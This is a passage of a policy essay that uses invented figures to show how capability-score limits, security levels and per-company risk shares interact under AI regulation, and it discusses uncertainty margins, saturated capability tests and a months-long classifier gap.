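Some invented relationships can show how a smaller share would change this pair. Suppose attackers can use the model only by stealing it. An unprotected model that scores 60% carries a 10% yearly risk, and each additional 10 points doubles that risk. Level 3 security removes 90% of the risk, which leaves the 1% in the example, and level 4 removes 97.5%. Now suppose the regulator decides that the 1% is a total for four companies and gives each a quarter of it.

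| Limit on the company's yearly risk | Highest score allowed with level 3 | Highest score allowed with level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the whole tolerance | 60% | 80% |
| 0.25%, one of four equal shares | 40% | 60% |
| 0.125%, the same share with a twofold safety margin | 30% | 50% |

With the smaller share, the company can keep the 60% limit if it moves to level 4, or stay at level 3 and lower the limit to 40%. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice they would mostly have to limit capability. For some dangers, developers could not buy the equivalent of level 4 at any price.

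The safety margin in the last row lowers the highest allowed score by another 10 points. A margin of two is about right if one standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of three, because the mean is then 1.8 times the median. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the margin has to be 14, and the highest score allowed with level 4 falls to about 22%. Better evidence could therefore raise the limit from 22% to about 50% without any change to the model or its security. As with the pesticide risk cup, companies would have a reason to pay for research that made the estimates more certain.

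Capability tests have weaknesses of their own. Campos and colleagues call for tests that produce upper-bound estimates, in which testers try as hard as a determined attacker would to draw out a model's abilities. They also want developers to repeat the tests during training and after release, since new tools can make an existing model more capable. But a test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. Models had nearly reached that point on Cybench by July 2026, and Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the commentary on the company's August report. Each time this happened, a regulator would have to replace the test and work out again how the results relate to risk.

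Safeguards also need continuous checks. According to the same commentary, Anthropic revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after disclosing that it had missed a gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) for eleven months. If the company in the example scored 60% and its security fell from level 4 to level 3 for eleven months of a year, its risk for that year would be about 0.94%, almost four times its share.
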